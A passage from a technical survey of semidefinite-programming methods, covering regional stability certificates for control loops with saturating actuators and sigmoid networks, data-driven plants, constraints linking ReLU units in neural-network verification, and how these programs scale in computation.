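| Generalized condition, no anti-windup | 0 | 1.7562 |
| Generalized condition | 0.0920 | 1.9165 |

Even without anti-windup, the generalized condition does better than the local sector with the best gain found for it. The final ellipse is nearly as large as possible in the x direction. It extends to about x = 5.0, computed from the published P, and the loop has an equilibrium at x = 5 from which the state does not return to zero.

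In the second example, an unstable aircraft model with two actuators, β was 3.0801 with the generalized condition and 1.7498 with the local sector. This comparison is less clean because the local sector required a search over fixed values of its two parameters. If that search missed the best values, it accounts for part of the gap.

For a single actuator and a given ellipsoid, the approach can give an exact test for contractive invariance. Li and Lin (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of the Maximal Contractively Invariant Ellipsoids of Linear Systems*, recall that earlier work derived a necessary and sufficient condition from the description of saturation as a mixture of u and w.

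### Only a region

The main objection to these certificates is that they cover only the region found. They guarantee nothing if the state starts outside the ellipsoid or a disturbance pushes it out.

Many unstable plants, however, have no global certificate, as the examples with x⁺ = 1.2x + sat(−kx) show. Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech note that a linear plant with limited commands can be globally stable only if no eigenvalue of A has absolute value above 1. Ferrante, Sanfelice and Tarbouriech (2022), in *Control Design under Actuator Saturation and Multi-Rate Sampling (Extended Version)*, also use regional stability, for a plant whose sensor measurements arrive at irregular times. The regional method can still prove any global result that the ordinary sector can, because setting H = 0 makes the strip the whole space and reduces the matrix inequality to the global test.

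This reply justifies using a region, but not a small one. The basin of attraction, which is the set of all starting points from which the state converges, is rarely an ellipsoid, and Alves Lima and Tarbouriech call describing it exactly an open problem. Mironchenko and colleagues point out that the certified ellipsoid is never even the largest of its shape. The matrix inequality is strict, so V decreases with some margin on the boundary and, by continuity, slightly beyond it.

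The size of the region also depends on what the program maximizes. It can enlarge a chosen shape, as in the example with the square, or maximize the ellipsoid's volume or the radius of the largest ball inside it. Regions from two papers are comparable only if both used the same criterion.

A regional certificate can still be unbounded in most directions. Mironchenko and colleagues control a heat equation with infinitely many modes, only finitely many of which fail to decay without control, and they apply the LMI to those modes alone. The certified set is an ellipsoid in the directions of those modes and is unbounded in all others, because the remaining modes decay by themselves once the control command decays.

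### Networks with smooth activations

La Bella and colleagues asked whether the condition extends to recurrent neural networks, in which part of each step's output becomes an input to the next. Their network is a model of the plant learned from data, and their controller is a linear feedback. The activation σ is a sigmoid with σ(0) = 0, slope 1 at zero, slopes between 0 and 1 elsewhere, and values in [−1, 1]. Examples are tanh and saturation with ū = 1.

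The ordinary sector holds for all of them, but the generalized condition does not. For example, with input 0.5 and w = 0.9, tanh outputs about 0.46, which is not between 0.5 and 0.9. Saturation avoids this problem because it returns every small input unchanged, whereas tanh shrinks it slightly.

One of their two replacements uses the difference ψ(v) = sat(v) − σ(v), where v is the input of the unit. ψ lies in a sector [0, θ], where θ is the largest value of ψ(v)/v. For tanh, the maximum is at v = 1, and θ = 1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.238. For v/(1 + |v|), θ = 0.5 (La Bella and colleagues use 0.52, which is also valid). The dead zone of v is v − σ(v) − ψ(v), so one can keep the generalized condition for saturation and add the sector constraint for ψ. The result is a single LMI with one extra signal per unit.

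The other replacement narrows the sector. For any number h > 0, σ lies in the sector [h/(1 + h), 1] as long as |v| stays below some bound v̄(h), which one finds numerically. For tanh the bounds are:

| h | Sector | Valid for \|v\| up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | [1/3, 1] | 2.98 |
| 1 | [1/2, 1] | 1.91 |
| 2 | [2/3, 1] | 1.29 |

This applies the same local sector to a sigmoid, but the direction of w is no longer free. Since h multiplies another unknown, one has to try a series of values for h and keep the one that gives the largest region.

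If the loop is stable near the origin, sector narrowing always certifies some region, because a large enough h makes the sector as narrow as necessary. The version with ψ has no such guarantee, because its sector [0, θ] does not shrink near zero. For tanh, the proof must allow for slopes as low as 0.76 there, although the true slope is 1. La Bella and colleagues prove that their LMI has a solution when θ is small enough, but the activation determines θ, so it may not be small enough.

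They tested both on a simulated pH neutralization process, in which the flow of an alkaline solution controls the pH. They trained an echo state network, a type of recurrent network, with three tanh units on 30,000 samples, taken every 25 seconds with flows between 14.35 and 16.35 millilitres per second. The network's fit to the data was 73 per cent. The controller uses the three network states and an integrator, which adds up the difference between the desired and the actual pH.

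The ordinary sector condition cannot certify this loop because it allows all the units to return zero, which leaves the integrator uncorrected. Both regional conditions produced controllers, but in both cases a tighter bound on how strongly disturbances affect the loop meant a smaller radius for the certified ellipsoid. At comparable performance, the version with ψ gave the larger radius. In simulation, the controllers from both methods steered the process to a pH of 7.

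However, the version with ψ ran into numerical problems with more than three units, while sector narrowing worked for every size tested, up to 50 units. The fixed θ may be part of the reason. Matrix size is an unlikely cause, since the main matrix would have only 42 rows even with ten units.

The certificate applies to the learned network, so its value for the real process depends on how well the network fits that process. La Bella and colleagues argue that the certificate is somewhat robust because it holds for every activation that satisfies the same sector conditions. This robustness does not extend to errors in the learned weights.

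Earlier regional results for neural-network controllers include one by Yin and others from 2021, for a feedforward network that controls an uncertain linear plant. In that work, the user fixes the local sector bounds before testing stability. La Bella and colleagues instead choose the region and the sector together.

### Plants known only through data

The LMI for a linear plant requires the matrices A and B, which Seuret and Tarbouriech replace with measurements. Each experiment records a state, the command that reached the plant, and the next state, which includes unknown bounded noise. Many pairs (A, B) may be consistent with the records, and the controller must work for all of them. Because these pairs satisfy a quadratic inequality built from the data, and A and B enter the main LMI linearly, a variant of the S-procedure turns the infinitely many requirements into one larger LMI with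 one additional multiplier. The inclusion condition does not contain A or B, so it stays the same.

Noise also acts on the plant while the controller is running, so the state cannot settle exactly at zero. The program therefore returns two ellipsoids of the same shape. A state that starts in the large one converges to the small one and stays there. The user has to choose a parameter μ between 0 and 1 that affects both sizes. A small μ gives a large outer ellipsoid, but it also makes the inner one much larger than the state's actual fluctuations.

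Their example is an unstable plant with two states and a limit of 5 on the command:

A = [0.8, 0.5 ; −0.4, 1.2], B = [0 ; 1].

When A and B are known, the noise vector has squared length at most 0.05, and μ = 0.4, the outer ellipsoid reaches 8.9 in the first state and 5.2 in the second. The inner ellipsoid is smaller by a factor of 8.9 in every direction.

The outer ellipsoids were smaller when computed from data instead of the model. They were larger with 20 experiments than with 5, as expected, since more data exclude more pairs (A, B). But with 5 experiments, the region was smaller for a squared noise bound of 0.05 than for 0.1. Seuret and Tarbouriech suggest that the random data for 0.05 happened to be less informative. Sizes based on so few experiments are therefore a poor guide to the method's typical results.

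Li, Huang and Zhao (2025), in *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation*, extend the approach to nonlinear plants of the form

x⁺ = A(x)x + B(x) sat(Kx).

One chooses a ball |x| ≤ r and finds the smallest and largest value of each matrix entry in it. The LMI must then hold for every combination of these extreme values. For two states and one actuator, there are at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and fewer if some entries are constant. In the data-based version, the entries are combinations of known functions with unknown coefficients, and the LMIs cover all coefficients consistent with the measurements.

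The certificate now has two limits. The bounds on the matrices hold only in the ball, and the generalized sector condition only where |Hx| ≤ ū. A decreasing V keeps the state in its ellipsoid, but the state can still leave the ball for a while if the ellipsoid is elongated. Li and colleagues therefore certify only the part of the ellipsoid inside a smaller ball, of radius

r₀ = r · √(λ_min/(λ_max − ε)),

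or r if that is smaller. Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P, and V falls by at least ε|x|² at each step. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 4 and ε is small, r₀ is about half of r. Choosing a larger r does not necessarily help, because the matrix entries then vary more and the LMIs may no longer have a solution.

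## Whether linking units tightens the bound

The encodings so far describe one operation at a time. For piecewise-linear operations these descriptions can be exact, in which case the constraints together describe the network completely. Raghunathan and colleagues built their program for ReLU networks this way, describing each unit exactly and using no constraints that involve two units. Fazlyab and colleagues, by contrast, add constraints on pairs of units to DeepSDP, and Khalife and colleagues list treating units independently among the main causes of loose bounds.

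The constraints that link units follow from the exact descriptions of the units, so a solver that used those descriptions exactly would gain nothing from them. A semidefinite program uses the constraints only through a weighted sum with constant weights, so adding a redundant constraint can still tighten its bound.

### Why exact units are not enough

Let two leaky ReLUs with α = 0.1 receive the same input x, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Their outputs y₁ and y₂ are equal, so y₁ − y₂ is always 0. A program with the input constraint x² ≤ 1 and the exact description of each unit can prove, at best, that y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0.45.

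To see why, take two points:

| | x | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second point | −1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

The outputs at the first point are correct. At the second, y₂ is wrong and violates y₂ ≥ 0.1x, but averaging this inequality over the two points gives 0 ≥ 0. All the other constraints hold at both points. If a weighted sum of the constraints and y₁ − y₂ − d is never positive, its average over the two points is not positive either, so d must be at least 0.45.

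The relaxed program has a separate unknown for the product y₁y₂. No constraint on a single unit contains this product, so the only limit on it is that the whole matrix must be positive semidefinite. In a network with many units, most of the unknowns are such products.

### Constraints on pairs of units

Within one run of a leaky ReLU network, the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ) lie on the same graph, so the chord between them has a slope in [α, 1]:

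(yᵢ − yⱼ − α(xᵢ − xⱼ))(yᵢ − yⱼ − (xᵢ − xⱼ)) ≤ 0.

DeepSDP's pairwise slope condition requires that if two units' inputs differ by δ, their outputs differ by an amount between αδ and δ. In the example the two inputs are equal, so the condition becomes (y₁ − y₂)² ≤ 0 and the bound drops from 0.45 to 0. The two units may be in different layers, provided both have the same leak slope α.

A second family of links uses the quantities

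pᵢ = yᵢ − αxᵢ and qᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ.

Neither is ever negative, and for each unit at least one of them is zero. Multiplying quantities from two different units gives four constraints:

pᵢpⱼ ≥ 0, qᵢqⱼ ≥ 0, pᵢqⱼ ≥ 0, pⱼqᵢ ≥ 0.

The slope condition follows from these products. Its left-hand side is

(pᵢ − pⱼ)(qᵢ − qⱼ) = pᵢqᵢ + pⱼqⱼ − pᵢqⱼ − pⱼqᵢ.

The first two terms on the right are zero by the exact description of each unit, and the other two are not positive. The slope condition is thus the sum of two products with equal weights. A program that includes the products can weight them separately and also use pᵢpⱼ and qᵢqⱼ. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that, for ReLU, slope conditions are in general redundant once the products and the single-unit equations are available.

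Products can also link units in max-pooling and saturation layers. For max pooling, y − xᵢ is nonnegative for every entry of every window, so the product of two such differences from different windows is also nonnegative. For saturation, the distances to the limits, ū − y and ū + y, are nonnegative and can be multiplied across units in the same way. Two saturated signals with the same saturation level also satisfy the slope condition with slopes in [0, 1].

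### The complete set for leaky ReLU

Vahedi Noori and colleagues determine which purely quadratic constraints hold for a whole layer of n units whose activation function has slope α for negative inputs and slope β for positive ones. Leaky ReLU is the case β = 1.

Fix a sign for each of the n inputs, and let D be the diagonal matrix with these signs, 1 or −1, on its diagonal. Every input vector with this sign pattern has the form x = Dt, where t has nonnegative entries. On this pattern the layer is linear, so y = Et, where E is diagonal with the entry β for each positive input and −α for each negative one. In one formula,

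E = αD + ½(β − α)(I + D).

Substituting x and y into a quadratic constraint with matrix M gives tᵀKt, where

K = [D; E]ᵀ M [D; E].

The constraint holds for every input with this sign pattern exactly when K is copositive. It therefore holds for all inputs exactly when K is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues first prove this for ReLU, where E = ½(I + D), and then extend it to leaky ReLU, which can be written in terms of ReLU by a linear change of variables.

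The product p₁q₂ shows why copositivity is the right condition. It is zero unless x₁ > 0 and x₂ < 0. In that case p₁ = (1 − α)t₁ and q₂ = (1 − α)t₂, so the quadratic form is (1 − α)²t₁t₂. This is nonnegative for nonnegative t but negative at t = (1, −1), so requiring K to be positive semidefinite would exclude this constraint.

The program replaces copositivity with the same relaxation used for max pooling, requiring each K to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. This relaxation is exact for up to four units. For five or more, it excludes some valid constraints, but every bound the program returns is still correct.

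### Bounds on feedforward networks

The numerical tests of linking described below all use ReLU, although most of the constraints have leaky ReLU versions. Fazlyab and colleagues came closest to testing linking with saturation when they verified a clipped neural controller, but they did not compare results with and without links for that controller.

To compare DeepSDP with other methods, Fazlyab and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each depth, with ten inputs, one output and normally distributed weights and biases. They bounded the output over a box that extends 0.2 in every direction from the point whose coordinates are all 1. The averages were:

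| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Program of Raghunathan and colleagues | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

The exact values, computed by integer programming, are reported only for the two smallest depths. DeepSDP's average bound is 5 per cent above the exact average with one hidden layer and 24 per cent above it with two. Raghunathan and colleagues' program gives a bound 1 per cent larger than DeepSDP's with one layer and 22 per cent larger with five.

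The advantage grows with depth, as one would expect if links between layers matter. But the table compares two complete programs that also differ in other ways, so it cannot show how much of the advantage comes from linking.

In a smaller experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues used random networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten units per layer. They enclosed each network's output set in a six-sided polytope, once with the pairwise slope conditions that link units and once without. The polytopes were smaller with these conditions, especially for deep networks. The paper reports the results as plots and gives no number for the size of the improvement.

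In their experiments, removing the links within a layer did not loosen the bounds, while links across layers were very effective at tightening them. They also found that most of the pairwise links were redundant, but they have no method for predicting which ones matter.

Links within a layer can still be useful. In the example with equal inputs, both units are in the same layer, and the link removes the entire error. The experiments used random weights, and a trained network may contain more units with similar inputs. It would be worth testing whether it does before dropping the links within layers.

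### Stability of loops with ReLUs

In a feedback loop, the same unit acts again at every time step, so constraints can link its values at different times. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat N consecutive steps as one large step with N copies of the ReLU. One of their examples is a linear system in feedback with a single ReLU,

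v(k+1) = 0.5v(k) − κ(2w(k) + 0.92w(k−1)),

where w(k) is the ReLU of v(k) and κ is the loop gain. They looked for the largest κ at which they could prove stability.

| Steps taken together, N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector and slope conditions | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.8636 | 0.8820 | 0.8911 |
| ReLU equation and products | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 4.2999 | 33.472 | 181.543 |

No proof based only on slopes in [0, 1] can establish stability at κ = 1.087, because the identity, w = v, has slope 1 and makes the loop unstable at that gain. The products exclude the identity, so proofs that use them can establish stability at higher gains. The ReLU loop returned to zero in all 20 simulations with κ = 100.

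The two rows differ in their links, and the second also uses the equation that describes each ReLU exactly. For N = 1, where there is nothing to link, this equation makes no difference. Part of the improvement from left to right arises because, with larger N, the Lyapunov function only has to decrease over N steps instead of at every step.

These margins do not carry over to leaky ReLU, although the constraints do. Let κ = 100, v(0) = 1 and w(−1) = 0. With the ReLU, v becomes −199.5, then −191.75, and halves at every step after that. With a leaky ReLU and α = 0.1, v becomes −199.5, then about 3,800, then about −756,000. This second loop is unstable, so no valid constraint can prove it stable.

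Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the complete set on a loop with four ReLUs and a gain κ on their channels. They could prove stability for κ below 0.699 with the products and the single-unit equations, and up to about 1.1016 with the complete set. The complete set also gave smaller bounds on how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances at the gains they compared, which went up to 0.6. Both sets of constraints link the units, so the experiment does not compare linking with no linking.

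The relaxation of copositivity explains the gap better than their inference that the complete set contains constraints the products cannot supply. In its general form, the product method allows any copositive matrix acting on the 2n quantities pᵢ and qᵢ, together with any multiple of the equations pᵢqᵢ = 0. If a quadratic form is nonnegative at every true input-output pair, adding a small multiple of the sum of all pᵢ² and qᵢ² and a large enough multiple of the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ makes it nonnegative for all nonnegative p and q. The squares keep it positive near the true pairs, and the products keep it positive everywhere else.

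The product method can therefore approximate every constraint in the complete set as closely as we like. The stability condition is a strict inequality, so it still holds under a small enough error, and both programs would reach the same gain if they tested copositivity exactly. With the usual relaxation, the complete set gives a tighter bound because it treats each sign pattern separately. For four ReLUs, it needs sixteen copositive matrices of size 4, for which the relaxation is exact. The product method needs one of size 8, for which the relaxation can lose information.

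### Constraints with memory

*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced dynamic constraints for layers of ReLUs in a loop. A filter stores the inputs and outputs of the last N steps, and the program multiplies nonnegative quantities from the current step by quantities from the stored steps. Unlike the method that treats several steps as one, this approach lets the Lyapunov function depend on the stored values as well as the current state.

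The constraints were tested on a small recurrent network with two ReLUs by bounding how much the loop can amplify a disturbance. Each column gives the number N of past steps that the filter stores. The method without memory treats N + 1 steps as a single large step.

| Constraints | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope conditions, several steps as one | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| Slope conditions with memory | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
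| ReLU products, several steps as one | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU products with memory | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

Adding a memory of one past step lowers the slope-based bound from 14.22 to 1.787, and using the products as well lowers it only to 1.554. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from the memory rather than from properties specific to ReLU. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that a longer memory never worsens the bound.

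The paper's constraints extend to leaky ReLU, which the paper does not cover. They consist of products of nonnegative quantities at different times, and the linear change of variables applies at each time separately. The filter's memory starts at zero, which is consistent because a leaky ReLU also maps zero to zero.

### Lipschitz bounds

Incremental constraints compare two runs, and each run of n units has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. The complete set of these constraints therefore needs 4ⁿ copositivity conditions, one for each pair of patterns. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive this set for ReLU. Their result also gives the complete set for leaky ReLU, because the differences satisfy Δy = αΔx + (1 − α)Δr, where Δr is the difference between the ReLU outputs.

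One test used a network with three inputs, two outputs and three ReLUs, two in the first hidden layer and one in the second. The standard constraints, with one multiplier per unit and no links between units, gave a Lipschitz bound of 1.2528. The complete set of constraints gave 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817.

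A direct calculation confirms this value. When all three ReLUs are active, the network is linear, and the published weights give it a gain of 1.1817. The gain is convex in each unit's slope, so its maximum over slopes between 0 and 1 occurs where every slope is 0 or 1. The other combinations of 0s and 1s all give smaller gains.

The slope restrictions on the individual units alone therefore imply the bound 1.1817. The standard program gives a bound 6 per cent higher because it combines these restrictions with constant multipliers, and the additional constraints close this gap. A leaky ReLU network with the same weights would have the same true Lipschitz constant, since its units also have a maximum slope of 1.

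Not every valid link helps. While studying such examples, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a new incremental constraint for two ReLUs:

(Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ)² + 2ΔyᵢΔyⱼ ≥ 0.

If Δxᵢ and Δxⱼ have the same sign, so do the output differences Δyᵢ and Δyⱼ, and both terms are nonnegative. If they have opposite signs, ΔyᵢΔyⱼ is at least ΔxᵢΔxⱼ, so the left-hand side is at least (Δxᵢ)² + (Δxⱼ)². The constraint is therefore valid, but adding it to the standard constraints did not change the bound of 1.2528.

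### When no links are needed

For some small networks, the exact description of each unit is enough. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives two conditions under which DeepSDP without links returns the exact bound for one hidden layer of ReLUs. The first covers a single unit whose input ranges over an interval with a nonnegative midpoint. The second covers a layer over a box in which each unit receives its own coordinate and the range of each unit's input has a nonnegative midpoint. In the second case no two units share an input, so there is nothing to link.

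When the midpoint condition fails, the best provable bound can exceed the true maximum. For −5 ≤ x ≤ 1, the true maximum is 1 for both a ReLU and a leaky ReLU with α = 0.1, but the best provable bound is 1.125 for the ReLU and about 1.056 for the leaky ReLU. Interval arithmetic gives 1 in both cases. Both exactness conditions carry over to leaky ReLU, because the relaxed problem still attains its maximum at the upper end of the interval and its minimum at the lower end.

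Azuma and colleagues also state that the relaxation is exact for every network with one hidden layer whose input set is a ball. This is incorrect. Let (x₁, x₂) range over the unit disc, and define

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = ½x₁ + (√3/2)x₂, z₃ = −½x₁ + (√3/2)x₂.

Six ReLUs receive z₁, z₂, z₃ and their negatives, and the network adds the outputs. The sum is |z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃|, whose maximum over the disc is 2. The semidefinite program cannot give a bound below 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

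The four inputs (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) show this when each unit's output is set to half its input plus 1/(2√2). Averaged over the four points, all the exact ReLU conditions hold, and the six outputs add up to 2.12. The published proof fails because it treats certain coefficients as constants although they depend on the outputs. With leaky ReLUs, the value the program allows and the true maximum are both multiplied by 1 − α, so for α = 0.1 the program allows 1.91 when the true maximum is 1.8.

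Linking pairs of units does not help here, since the slope conditions and all the products also hold on average over the four points. A constraint on all six units does. Because z₂ = z₁ + z₃, the largest of the three absolute values is always the sum of the other two. If we call them a, b and a + b, then

8(a² + b² + (a + b)²) − 3(2a + 2b)² = 4(a − b)² ≥ 0.

So 3(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃|)² ≤ 8(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²). The sum of squares equals 1.5(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 1.5 on the disc. The square of the output is therefore at most 4, so the bound on the output is 2, which is its true maximum.

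## What each encoding costs as networks grow

A tighter encoding helps only if a solver can solve the resulting program in the time available, and researchers disagree about whether the extra tightness is worth the longer computation. Khalife and colleagues argue that safety-critical systems justify long computations, which take place offline. The leading competition tools instead compute loose bounds very quickly, split the problem into cases and bound each case again.

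### Counting one small network

Take a network whose input is an 8×8 greyscale image. A 3×3 convolution with four channels, padded so that the image keeps its size, feeds 256 leaky ReLUs. Max pooling with 2×2 windows leaves 64 values, a linear layer combines them into one command, and a clip limits the command to [−1, 1]. In the DeepSDP inequality, the three kinds of encoding have these sizes:

| | Sector or gain | Exact | Exact, all units linked |
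|---|---|---|---|
| Variables for the input | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Variables for leaky ReLU | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Variables for pooling | 64 | 192 | 192 |
| Variables for the clip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows of the matrix, with the constant | 386 | 514 | 514 |
| Multipliers for the input box | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Multipliers for leaky ReLU | 256 | 768 | 768 |
| Multipliers for pooling | 64 | 576 | 576 |
| Multipliers for the clip | 1 | 3 | 3 |
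| Multipliers for links | 0 | 0 | 402,304 |

The first column uses the gain constraint y² ≤ x₁² + … + x₄², which holds for values as well as differences because the maximum is one of the entries. The second column uses pairwise trees for pooling and the three exact constraints for saturation. The third adds the four products for every pair of units, counting each pairwise maximum as a unit.

Pooling accounts for the whole increase in matrix size, because each tree needs two extra variables. An exact leaky ReLU needs only two more multipliers, and describing the clip exactly adds almost nothing to the problem because there is only one. The copositive description of a 2×2 window would keep the matrix at 386 rows, but it needs 27 unknowns and four small semidefinite conditions per window.

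Links leave the matrix at 514 rows but increase the number of multipliers almost 300-fold. The complete set for the leaky ReLUs alone would need 2²⁵⁶ copositivity conditions. Layer-by-layer Lipschitz programs avoid much of this growth because their convolutional conditions do not depend on image size.

The effect of these counts on running time depends on how the program is passed to the solver. At each step, an interior-point method solves a system of linear equations, with either one equation per multiplier or one per matrix entry. For the exact encoding, one equation per multiplier gives 1,411 equations, which take about 16 megabytes to store. One per matrix entry gives 132,355, which take about 140 gigabytes. With all the links, the system with one equation per multiplier needs 1.3 terabytes.

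*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* states that the running time of interior-point methods grows with the sixth power of the number of units, and their memory use with the fourth. These rates fit the second form. The memory rate implies about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 units.

### Measured times

Fazlyab and colleagues timed DeepSDP on the random ReLU networks for which they also compared bounds. The averages, in seconds, were:

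| Hidden layers | Integer programming | DeepSDP | Program of Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 25.96 | 8.26 | 4.71 |
| 3 | – | 34.18 | 31.20 |
| 4 | – | 78.95 | 94.74 |
| 5 | – | 164.63 | 207.77 |

Linear programming took negligible time at every depth. With one hidden layer, integer programming found the exact maximum 20 times faster than DeepSDP found an upper bound. Adding a second layer made integer programming about 650 times slower but DeepSDP only 10 times slower. From two layers to five, DeepSDP's running time grew slightly faster than the cube of the depth.

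The complete set of constraints grows differently, because it requires 4ⁿ copositivity conditions for n ReLUs, which is 64 for three ReLUs and more than a million for ten. For the loop with four ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues needed 22.1 seconds to compute 20 bounds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the products and single-unit equations. For the Lipschitz bound of a network with three ReLUs, the complete set took 3.6 seconds and the standard constraints took 0.3 seconds.

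In May 2026, Khalife and colleagues compared their semidefinite program with three tools that propagate sets or bounds through a network. CORA uses zonotopes, which are linear images of boxes. NNV uses star sets, a way of representing polyhedra. α-CROWN uses linear bounds, and the α in its name has nothing to do with the leak slope. The test covered 27 network shapes, with 100 random networks for each. These are average times in seconds for four of the shapes:

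| Inputs, hidden layers, width | SDP, nine constraints per unit | SDP, two per unit | NNV | α-CROWN | CORA | Width of α-CROWN's intervals relative to the first SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 16 | 3.66 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 23.16 | 0.026 | −24.5% |
| 10, 2, 64 | 10.82 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 4.03 | 0.032 | +2.0% |
| 40, 2, 64 | 17.67 | 2.55 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 0.040 | +18.7% |
| 40, 6, 64 | 378.0 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 0.123 | +24.8% |

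All these networks use tanh, so the experiment gives evidence about how much computation semidefinite programs need, but not about how tight the encodings are for leaky ReLU, pooling or saturation. The times are only roughly comparable, because α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on a desktop computer.

Tripling the number of layers at width 64 made the semidefinite program take 21 times as long to solve with 40 inputs and 28 times as long with 10. The growth is again close to cubic, far below the sixth power.

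The number of constraints per unit matters as much as the choice of method. With only two constraints per unit, the semidefinite program was slightly faster than α-CROWN on the largest networks, but its intervals were 84 per cent wider than with nine constraints, and also wider than α-CROWN's.

CORA's intervals for the largest networks were 29 per cent wider than those of the full program, but CORA was about 3,000 times faster. In the time the full program takes, CORA could analyse about 3,000 pieces of the input set separately. This would allow only a coarse split, since halving just 12 of the 40 input ranges gives 4,096 pieces.

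The semidefinite program tightened the bounds much less on a trained network. Khalife and colleagues analysed a tanh controller with 27 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, computing bounds in 360 directions. Their program took 28.5 seconds, compared with 3.6 for α-CROWN, and its bounds were on average only 1.2 per cent tighter. One controller is not conclusive, but the result gives reason to doubt that networks used in practice will show the 25 per cent gain found on random networks.

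### Making the program smaller

One remedy uses the zeros in the large matrix to split it into smaller blocks. The single-ReLU proof of y ≤ 1 used a matrix with the rows (−1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Its corner entries are zero because the input x and the constant 1 are never multiplied together, so the matrix is the sum of two overlapping blocks, each with the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both blocks are negative semidefinite, so the full matrix is too, and checking the blocks is enough.

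Xue and colleagues prove that DeepSDP's matrix splits in a similar way when each constraint involves only neighbouring layers. The pattern of nonzero entries has to be chordal, which means that in its graph every cycle of four or more points has an edge joining two non-consecutive points. To make the pattern chordal, they treat a few zeros as nonzero. The resulting small LMIs together have a solution exactly when the large one does, so the split loses no accuracy. They then split most of the blocks again. They observed no loss of accuracy from this second split, but only conjecture that there is never any.

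The test networks predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, and copies chained in sequence predict several steps ahead. On a computer with 692 gigabytes of memory, DeepSDP sometimes ran out at 12 hidden layers of 40 units, where the matrix has about 484 rows. The doubly split version scaled best and was run on chains of up to 30 steps, the longest with 4,800 units.

DeepSDP was slow partly because of the form of its program. Converting the program to its dual before calling the solver often made it more than ten times faster, and it then ran faster than the singly split version in nearly all the longer tests. Xue and colleagues found this surprising. The conversion probably helps because it replaces one equation per matrix entry with one per multiplier.

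Splitting by layers helps deep networks much more than wide ones, because each block must contain two neighbouring layers. In the 8×8 example with exact pooling, the largest block still has 385 of the original 514 rows. A convolution has many more zeros, since each unit depends on only nine pixels, but splitting by layers does not use them. The split also rules out links between distant layers, and Fazlyab and colleagues found links across layers the most effective.

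Fixing units whose sign is known also shrinks the matrix. If interval bounds fix the signs of 200 of the 256 leaky ReLUs, the exact encoding shrinks from 514 rows to 314, and if running time grows cubically, it falls to about a quarter. Similarly, when the lower bound of one entry in a pooling window exceeds the upper bounds of the other three, that entry is always the maximum, so the window needs none of its three variables.

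This remedy can interfere with the previous one. Substituting y = αx for an inactive leaky ReLU connects the layer after it directly to the layer before it, so a block may have to cover three layers. Removing an inactive ReLU adds no such connection because its output is zero.

To keep the number of links manageable, Khalife and colleagues divide the units into blocks of at most ten and apply the product constraints only within each block. For the 256 leaky ReLUs in the example, this reduces the number of products from 130,560 to 4,560. They form the blocks either by taking units in order, possibly across layers, or by grouping units in one layer that have similar incoming weights. The second method suits pairs of units with nearly the same input, where links help most.

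They tested these blocks on ACAS Xu, a standard set of ReLU networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The table gives the average interval width for the first of five outputs; the other four show the same pattern.

| Method | Width | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ReLU constraints | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| Exact constraints and linked blocks | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| The same with tighter bounds on each unit | 93.1 | 258 s per bound, plus the tightening |
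| NNV | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |

A network needs ten bounds, two for each output, which take about 83 seconds in total with the exact constraints and about 40 minutes with the linked blocks. The exact constraints alone halve the width of α-CROWN's bounds but take 27 times as long. Linking removes another 30 per cent but takes 29 times as long again. For these networks, describing each unit exactly therefore tightened the bounds far more, relative to the added running time, than linking units did.

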